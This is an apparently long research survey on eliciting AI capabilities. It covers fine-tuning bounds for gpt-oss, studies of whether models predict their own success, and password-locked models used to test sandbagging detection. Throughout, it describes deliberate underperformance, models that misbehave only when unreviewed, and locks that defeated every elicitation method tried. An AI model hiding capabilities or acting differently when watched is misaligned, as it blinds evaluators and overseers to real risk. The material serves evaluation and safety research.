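The study supports, roughly, the claim that an attacker with a few million dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model, could not have made gpt-oss much better than o3 on these biology tests using the methods available in August 2025. Most of the tests are harmless proxies for steps in making a weapon, so applying the results to real attacks requires a further argument. The claim doesn't cover governments or rival AI companies.

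It also does not cover attackers who benefit from somebody else's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result. An attacker with a small budget could then start from the improved version. This was outside the study's threat model, but people commonly retrain open models and publish the results, so limiting each attacker's budget rules out less than it appears to.

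Wallace and colleagues give no date until which their result holds, and it is hard to see how they could. Clymer's remedy of regular retesting would let OpenAI discover that the bound had failed, but by then it couldn't withdraw the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers should set more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones. The danger from a model may shrink with time, since attackers have little reason to improve it once a stronger one is available. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each look like a small step could still bring open models to a dangerous level.

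Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They add that the field has no standard for which modifications a worst-case test should include. Because other developers had not reported such tests, Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with rival open models that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way. This comparison overstates gpt-oss's abilities relative to its rivals, which makes the estimate of added risk more cautious.

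### Guarantees and forecasts

People disagree about upper bounds partly because they expect different things from a bound. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, published a post about the "evals gap", the shortage of tests good enough for the decisions that depend on them. In the discussion that followed, under the heading *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a sceptic objected that no set of tests could show that a model lacks a capability, whatever elicitation methods people later invent. In reply, a defender of the post agreed, and distinguished strict guarantees from probabilistic predictions.

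Let C be the highest score that anyone will get from the model within a given budget and by a given date, and let c be the score at which the model becomes dangerous. A strict guarantee is a proof that C < c, even for techniques that nobody has invented yet. A probabilistic prediction gives a distribution for C. The developer might then treat the model as dangerous unless the probability that C < c is at least 95%. According to the reply, such predictions are achievable but strict guarantees are not.

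To make such a prediction, evaluators could measure how the score rises as they put more effort into elicitation, then extrapolate to ten or a hundred times the effort, with an allowance for better methods. Wallace and colleagues did this on a small scale by fitting a curve to a model's results on professional-level security puzzles. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage that many attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

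Curves like this one project the results of more of the same effort. They don't predict the new harness or the extra sentence that makes a score jump, so the forecaster must also guess how often such jumps happen and how large they are. She can improve that guess by keeping a record of how past forecasts turned out. If developers published 95% bounds for a hundred models, about five should later prove too low. If thirty did, the forecasters were overconfident.

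The record would build up more slowly than that suggests, because a new elicitation technique usually works on many models at once, so the bounds would tend to fail together. A hundred forecasts might all hold for two years and then thirty might fail in a month, and the first two years would have given little warning.

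## Whether a model knows its own capabilities

A developer who wants to forecast a model's best score usually works from test results and a record of past forecasts. She could also ask the model, which takes almost no effort and is possible even for tasks that nobody has turned into a test. The answers are only useful if they tend to be right, which researchers can check by comparing a model's predictions with its results. Many researchers ask for in-advance confidence, which is the model's estimate of the probability that it will succeed at a task, given before it tries.

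### The early case for self-knowledge

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, distinguished between judging an answer the model has already given and predicting, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make such predictions and tested them across different tasks. *Search2Skill* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models are largely, though not perfectly, aware of where their capabilities end.

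But a model can often predict whether it will succeed without knowing anything about itself. For example, almost anyone would guess that a language model will give the wrong population for a small village in 1871. To show that a model has self-knowledge, researchers need evidence that it predicts its own performance better than a well-informed outsider does.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether the number they would give to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 would be even or odd. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

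They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the stronger model and had trained on as many examples of Llama's behaviour. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, without training it on any descriptions of the change, and its predictions changed to match its new behaviour. Both results suggest that a model can use information about itself that an observer of its past answers does not have.

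This is good evidence of self-knowledge, but it covers very little. The method failed when models had to predict something about a long output, such as a story, and the training did not help with related tasks. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might work out its answer internally and then report a property of it, which is plausible for a single number but hard to imagine for a proof of several hundred lines. To know what it can do, a model must also know whether its answer will be correct, and a model that correctly predicts it will answer "8" may not know whether 8 is right.

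### Tests based on what models do

Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about minds, so they can produce a convincing description of their own thinking whether or not it is accurate. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by adapting tests that psychologists use on animals. An animal can't report that it is unsure, but it can decline a trial that it expects to fail. (Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.)

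In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate performs on 50 questions. It then gets new questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can tell what it knows should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers to the same questions, so he could check whether it did. He also controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as a question's topic and length.

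After these controls, many of the 17 models still passed more often than chance would explain on the questions they had got wrong. The effect was weak, with the highest partial correlation at 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the decisions with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the possible answers, instead of with whether it had been right. Newer models generally did better. The game probably understates what some models know about their own capabilities, because they rarely passed even when the teammate had a perfect record.

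The Second Chance Game tests something closer to what Binder and colleagues studied. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have said. In results Ackerman presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both question sets in a way that other strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain. The pattern of successes differed from the one in the Delegate Game, so judging whether one knows an answer and predicting what one will say seem to be separate skills.

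In a simpler example, *Search2Skill* let four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models either answer science questions directly or search for outside help. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they ended up getting wrong. That is a useful signal, but the models may have been responding simply to how hard the questions looked.

### Predicting success on 1,140 coding tasks

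In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how confident models were, before attempting programming tasks, that they would succeed. Programming is closer to the work people want from models. They tested models from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI (including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1 and o1) and Anthropic (including Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5). The newest were GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

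In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing a task it had claimed it could solve would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted each task in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its estimate.

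They looked at two properties of the estimates. One is overconfidence, the difference between the success rate a model predicts and the rate it achieves. The other is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model solves half the tasks, and gives 95% to every task it solves and 90% to every task it fails. It overestimates its success rate by 42.5 percentage points, but its AUROC is 1, and anyone with a record of its estimates and results can treat 90% as a prediction of failure. If the same model gave 50% to every task, its average estimate would be exactly right, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it.

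Every model in the experiment was overconfident. Most had an AUROC above chance, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they could solve. More capable models did not generally do better on either measure, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC seemed to improve. But the Claude models started from a low level, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

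Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers to compare the models with. They cite a study by Trent Cash and co-authors in which models predicted their performance on trivia and on interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better. The AUROC scores in that study were similar to those Barkan and colleagues found, so the models may not be unusually bad at predicting their own performance.

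### Whether models learn from failure

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model's code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The prompt included the earlier contracts and their results, along with advice to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Each trial had nine contracts, each for a task the model either could or could not solve. That allows 2^9 = 512 possible sequences, and they ran one trial for each. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would make an average of $4.50 per trial.

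The models responded quite differently to experience. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much better decisions with experience. But Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so general capability doesn't fully explain the differences.

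The models that improved became only slightly better at telling the two kinds of task apart, as measured by AUROC, and several smaller models became worse. The gains came mainly from accepting fewer tasks. The successful models could already rank tasks somewhat better than chance, and they began to use that ranking once they stopped accepting nearly everything. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after a run of contracts that offered only even odds.

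The researchers also checked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit from a contract is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so somebody who cares only about expected profit should accept whenever p is above 0.5. The models mostly kept to a threshold of this kind, but a more cautious one. Given what they predicted, their decisions were roughly rational. They still could have done better, because the predictions were too high.

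The design limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They adjusted the selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model could therefore have earned the full $4.50 by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing how it differs from the others.

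### Confidence during longer tasks

In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran 499 of its 500 tasks, omitting one because of a technical problem. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or a piece of code. After each call, it estimated the chance that it would eventually fix the bug. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the model gathered more information about the problem.

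All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose early on and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which made their estimates more informative, but it also rose gradually on the tasks they failed. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures. Models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others.

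This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a model's confidence to decide when to stop an expensive task. If a Sonnet model grows more confident over 50 tool calls, the increase may reflect only the number of calls it has made.

Overconfidence may make one kind of deception easier to catch. To hide its ability by aiming for a particular low score, a model has to predict which tasks it can solve. Suppose it can solve 60 of 100 tasks, predicts that it can solve 90, and aims to score 50. It deliberately fails 40 of the 90. If it picks those 40 at random, and the 90 include all 60 tasks it can solve, it will score only about 33. Barkan and colleagues think such errors would probably be large enough to notice in current models, but that later models could quickly become better at judging their own abilities.

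### Better questions and better training

Self-assessment is a capability, so a low score on these tests may partly reflect how researchers asked. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence and six other things, including how much effort a task took and how able they were to do it. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated successes from failures better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average, though choosing the best of seven after seeing the results somewhat inflates the gain. The main experiments asked for ratings after the model had answered, so they measure hindsight more than forecasting, but the researchers report that ratings given before answering also helped.

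Training makes a much larger difference. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while afterwards a probe read it from their hidden states. Still, the improvement appeared in every model and dataset.

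Yax and colleagues then investigated what the models had learned. On questions close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy. On more distant questions it followed what they call output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. They define it as

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if the model favours no option and 1 if it always picks the same one.

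Suppose a medical question has four options, of which B is correct. A model puts 97% of its probability on C and 1% on each of the others, so it gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, and its consistency is about 0.88. If it put the 97% on B instead, its accuracy would be 0.97, but its consistency would be the same. A confidence estimate that follows consistency is equally high in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the error.

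The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too confident on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99) and less strongly with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic assessed themselves on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

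Yax and colleagues explain this by saying that a model has direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. If it learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, it may be unable to tell them apart. It can do better on questions similar to the training questions because it has learned which kinds it tends to get right, as an outside observer could from its results. The explanation fits facts that a model recalls, which are all the experiment covers. A model that can check its work, for instance by running its code, has another source of evidence.

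An evaluator can also measure consistency herself by asking the same question twenty times. So on unfamiliar topics, she may save some effort by using a trained model's confidence, but learn little that she couldn't learn from its answers.

Training a model to assess itself can also change the ability it is assessing. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger system. When they fine-tuned the models simply to output the right decision, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved performance almost completely and usually produced better decisions.

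Their results also show that an accurate average can hide poor self-knowledge. After one form of fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it made the right decision on only 79.0% of the questions, fewer than if it had tried them all. After reinforcement learning, it made the right decision on 87.8%.

### Whether the knowledge is about the model itself

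A model that predicts its success fairly well may still be judging only how hard the task is for models in general, as it could have done with the $1 contracts. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested for knowledge specific to each model by asking 15 models to predict aspects of their own responses. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best at predicting which words it would associate with a given word, scoring 63%. Models did better on average at predicting whether they would refuse a request, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%. When they ranked questions by how difficult they would find them, the larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%.

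According to Ezra and colleagues, these results occur because a model cannot run itself to see what it would do. A harness could let it do this by providing a tool that sends questions to a copy of the model. But the model would then be testing itself from outside, and a failure would be as hard to interpret as in a test run by anyone else.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what models say about themselves with what they say about AI in general. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations that mostly concern behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was slightly higher,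 at 0.28, when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead.

One of the nine evaluations measures capability, in the form of how well a model does in different subjects. The researchers tried several ways of predicting which subjects a model would find easy or hard:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's results |
|---|---|
| The model's estimates for itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
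| The model's estimates for capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 |

So someone who wants to know which subjects a model will find hard should look at how other models did before asking the model itself, partly because models tend to find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in this evaluation was specific to the model, which left very little for self-knowledge to predict. But models were no better at identifying their own tendencies on evaluations where they differed much more from one another.

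The models also described themselves too favourably, giving lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent. They overstated their skill in the coding experiments. A developer who asks a model about a dangerous skill can't be sure whether it will overstate or understate that skill, because claiming it would make the model look both more capable and more harmful.

These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained each model on its own behaviour and asked it about short answers to particular prompts. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on its own record could teach it to make narrow predictions about itself, but the gains did not carry over well to other behaviour, and the fine-tuning changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) write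 that it is unclear whether language models have genuine metacognition, partly because researchers use the word for many different things.

The general picture of AI in these answers might come from text about earlier systems. A model's training data ends before the model exists, so any descriptions of language models in it are mostly of older ones, and the model might repeat them when asked what it can do. The comparison with generic AI agents fits this explanation but doesn't show where the answers come from. The results of Barkan and colleagues count against its simplest version, because one would expect models describing weaker predecessors to underestimate their own coding ability, and every model tested overestimated it.

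### Forecasting what a model could learn

All of these experiments concern what a model can do or would do as it is, and accurate forecasts of present success do not reveal what it could learn. Suppose our mathematician has two sets of theorems, and the model estimates a 2% chance of proving each theorem. It fails on almost all of them, so its estimates are accurate. She then adds ten worked proofs to the prompt, and the model proves most of the first set. It still can't prove the second set after fine-tuning on fifty thousand examples. She couldn't have predicted this difference from the estimates, because they were the same for both sets.

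In-advance confidence is an estimate of P(success | θ, c), where θ stands for the model's current parameters and c for its current prompt. A forecast of in-context learning estimates P(success | θ, c′), where c′ is a prompt with more material in it. A forecast of fine-tuning estimates P(success | θ′, c), where θ′ stands for the parameters that fine-tuning would produce. To make that forecast, a model would have to predict how training would change it. The signal that Yax and colleagues found doesn't help with this prediction, because a model that is consistently wrong about something might need either three or three thousand examples to correct it.

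A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could ask a model how well it would do on several tasks after a stated amount of training, train copies of it, and compare the results with the forecasts. They would also need a different model to forecast the same training runs, to see whether the first had any special knowledge of itself. A single search of a large preprint archive found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The $1 contracts come close in one respect, since the models had to adjust to their own successes and failures. But the models predicted only whether they would succeed on the next task, and nobody asked them how much they would improve.

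The system in *MAGELLAN* (2025) may come closest to a model forecasting its own learning. It adds a module to a language-model agent that estimates the agent's learning progress, roughly how fast it is improving, on a large set of goals in a text-based environment. The module uses the agent's own language model to identify related goals, so experience with one goal informs its estimates for others. The agent mastered all the goals when these estimates guided its practice. However, estimates of current progress don't establish the limit of what an agent can learn. An agent making no progress on a goal may never learn it, or may not yet have found the first step.

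Language models can also forecast other models' training to some extent. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 was perfect. On smooth curves of training loss (a measure of prediction error), the best language model scored 0.66, about the same as the 0.62 of a program that only extrapolates curves. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best extrapolation program scored 0.13. A third of the best model's advantage on the reward curves came from reading about the experiment.

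These forecasts are for runs already under way, which are much easier to predict than training that hasn't begun. No method could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail. A forecast of loss is also not enough to predict which tasks the finished model will be able to do.

The forecasting skill doesn't seem to depend on introspection. When Zhao and colleagues added related runs to the prompt, the error on loss curves fell by 39%, and a small open model they trained on public logs matched the best language model on those curves. A developer usually has such logs for her own models, but a model has them only if she puts them in its prompt, and another model could use them just as well.

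## Whether elicitation finds capabilities known to be present

When testers can't get a skill out of an ordinary model, nobody knows whether they missed it or the model never had it. To estimate s, the probability that tests would reveal a capability if the model had it, researchers therefore need models whose abilities they already know. They make these by training a model to show a skill only when its prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can check that the skill is still there, and testers without the password can then try to bring it out.

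Researchers often report the result as the share of the hidden performance that testers recovered:

recovery = (a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the model's accuracy without the password, a₁ is its accuracy with the password, and a is its accuracy after elicitation. Suppose our mathematician's model proves 60 theorems out of 100 with the password and 10 without it. If she fine-tunes it without knowing the password and it then proves 45, she has recovered 70% of the gap. The figure can exceed 100% if training takes the model past its score with the password, and it is negative if her efforts make the model worse.

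### The first password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) because they knew of only a few natural cases in which testers had missed a capability. Most of their models had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model unless given the password. The hidden skills were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

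Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution gives the model more information and is harder to memorise.

Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover performance on others. After 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, the models did as well across mathematics as they did after training on all its branches. Results on MMLU varied more by subject. Training on one subject helped with others even when each had its own password. This is useful to evaluators who have good demonstrations for only some of the relevant tasks.

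The method failed when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it, but often remained far below their own performance with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. Clymer raised the same worry about models that are better than their human demonstrators. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, which weakens any conclusions from those tests.

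If testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining bugs. It worked much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

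### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on two kinds of test model, the ordinary password-locked model and a "circuit-broken" model. The circuit-broken model was trained further to disrupt its internal activity when the password is missing, which makes the skill harder to recover. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and code generation.

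On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

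Later measurements complicate that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran a range of methods on both kinds of test model from *The Elicitation Game*. Each kind came in two versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. The base version only predicts text, while the instruct version also follows instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent, not the share of the gap recovered. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

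| Method | Password-locked (base) | Password-locked (instruct) | Circuit-broken (base) | Circuit-broken (instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
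| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training edits to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Niyigaba and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It edits attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They looked for the heads whose links with similar heads weakened most when a model was underperforming, and trained small edits to those heads alone.

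Fine-tuning did worse than a few worked examples on the password-locked models, although the earlier recommendation would lead an evaluator to expect the opposite. The number of demonstrations may explain much of this. Elsewhere in the study, Niyigaba and colleagues compare training sets of four and sixteen examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. An evaluator who fine-tuned once, with a handful of examples, could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill.

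Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models that they had built, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, while adding noise recovered at most 3%.

They also challenged the finding that steering fails. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to a model's hidden state h along some direction v. Le and colleagues instead set the state's value along v to t, the value it has when the model is answering honestly:

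h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the same eleven models. In one small model, the value was −28 when the skill was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised the value from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then climbed steeply. A smaller increase would have barely changed accuracy, so the tester would have had no sign that she was close to unlocking the skill.

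However, Le and colleagues measured the honest value with the password switched on, which a real evaluator couldn't do. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap in a test on hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning requires correct answers but no examples of the model being honest.

Everything they tried failed on their own circuit-broken model. Their method, grafting, scored −11%, and nothing else, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The model still had the skill, because with the password it was within four percentage points of its original accuracy. They did not try every known attack, and they note that more flexible ones have beaten circuit-breaking in other settings. Still, an evaluator with the usual tools would have wrongly reported that this model lacked the skill.

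The result also depends on how testers score the answers. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap on the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%.

### Testers who don't know which models are hiding something

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew that each model had a hidden skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more realistic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately scored below their ability, unless given a password. A blue team had to work out which two.

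The blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It judged one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging on nearly every test. Prompting misled the team because some prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, improved the honest models as much as useful prompts improved the sandbagging ones.

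The team then had 80 more hours, during which it could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on one correct solution raised its score on each task above what it scored with the password, and the team changed its verdict on Cedar. The team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

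Training on other tasks did not expose Oak. Training on one subject has recovered performance in others, but those models were underperforming in all the subjects. If a model hides a skill in one narrow area, the demonstrations may have to come from that area.

Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to an evaluator who wants an upper bound, because she can use the higher score. But fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning may have taught Oak some of that ability rather than recovered it.

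### Fine-tuning only a few parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to use the speed of learning as evidence of what a model already contains. They studied behaviours, such as failing to mention an obvious danger, rather than skills. All of their models were capable of these behaviours, but some showed them only in particular circumstances. Most models will pick up a behaviour if training changes every parameter, and none will if it changes too few. Between these extremes, a model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

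The score is the strength of the behaviour after limited training divided by its strength after full training. A score near 1 means that changing a few parameters was almost as effective as changing them all.

In one study, researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, plus a well-behaved control for each. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters on open examples of the behaviour distinguished them in all five pairs. The same method also distinguished seven models built by other researchers from the model they were based on, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it.

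It also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Another group's large search had found prompts that made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code. With 5% of the add-on's parameters trained, the model scored 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the search had failed to find, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Google's Gemma 3 gave a similar result for expressions of emotional distress.

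The method missed "laziness", in which a model does only part of a list of tasks. When Kane and colleagues dropped the controls and tried to identify each model's behaviour by comparing that model with the other four, the lazy model struggled to learn even laziness. The best share of parameters differed between behaviours, so an auditor would have to try several shares. The auditor would also need to suspect the behaviour already, since the method requires examples of it. Kane and colleagues don't report how often the method misses hidden behaviours or raises false alarms.

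### Whether planted hiding resembles accidental hiding

Most capabilities that evaluators miss are probably latent by accident, because nobody has thought of the right prompt. Password-locked models are useful for judging these cases only if accidentally latent skills respond to elicitation in roughly the same way as locked ones.

There is some reason to think that elicitation also works on capabilities hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with something closer to a natural quirk: a model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with different notation. Fine-tuning fixed this just as easily. They also trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the beginning instead of acquiring it later. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small. Accidental hiding also involves no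 adversary, and Taylor and colleagues think that their red team's models may have been harder to catch than models that come to underperform by accident.

But a locked skill is unusually ready for use, because researchers typically train the model to do the task well before hiding the skill behind a password. A skill that is latent by accident has had no such training. Its parts may be spread across habits the model learned for other purposes, and eliciting it may take far more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this, and consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

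The locks may also be too easy to remove. In two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a weak model's poor answers slightly raised its accuracy, which suggests that almost any training weakens the lock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on a test model whose hidden knowledge is easy to elicit reflects the weakness of the model, not the strength of the method. Le and colleagues found that the direction in a model's hidden states that marked underperformance differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused it. A direction found in models underperforming because of a prompt recovered almost nothing from password-locked ones. If capabilities hidden by accident are hidden in yet another way, methods that succeed on locked models may not find them.

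The password in a locked model also simulates a missing prompt rather than a missing harness. Some of the largest accidental failures, such as GPT-4 Turbo's on software flaws, came from the harness, and recovery rates from locked models don't show how often evaluators miss a capability that way.

The objections seem strong enough that nobody should apply the published rates directly to accidental cases. The claim that one demonstration is usually enough may be true only of skills that somebody has refined and then hidden. A method that fails on a simple password lock is probably not good enough for a serious evaluation, but one that succeeds may not be good enough either.

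A set of capabilities that were latent by accident and later found would settle the matter. Researchers could look for them in old open-weight models that failed a task until someone discovered a prompt that worked. They could give testers who don't know the prompt both the original model and a copy in which they had locked a skill of similar difficulty, with equal time and data for each. Kane and colleagues did something like this for a single behaviour in Qwen, although they already knew what to look for. If the testers recovered about as much in both cases, locked skills would be a fair substitute for accidentally latent ones. If they recovered 95% of the locked skills and 30% of the others, the high rates published so far would mostly reflect how easy the locks are to open.

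## Whether training reveals a capability or creates one

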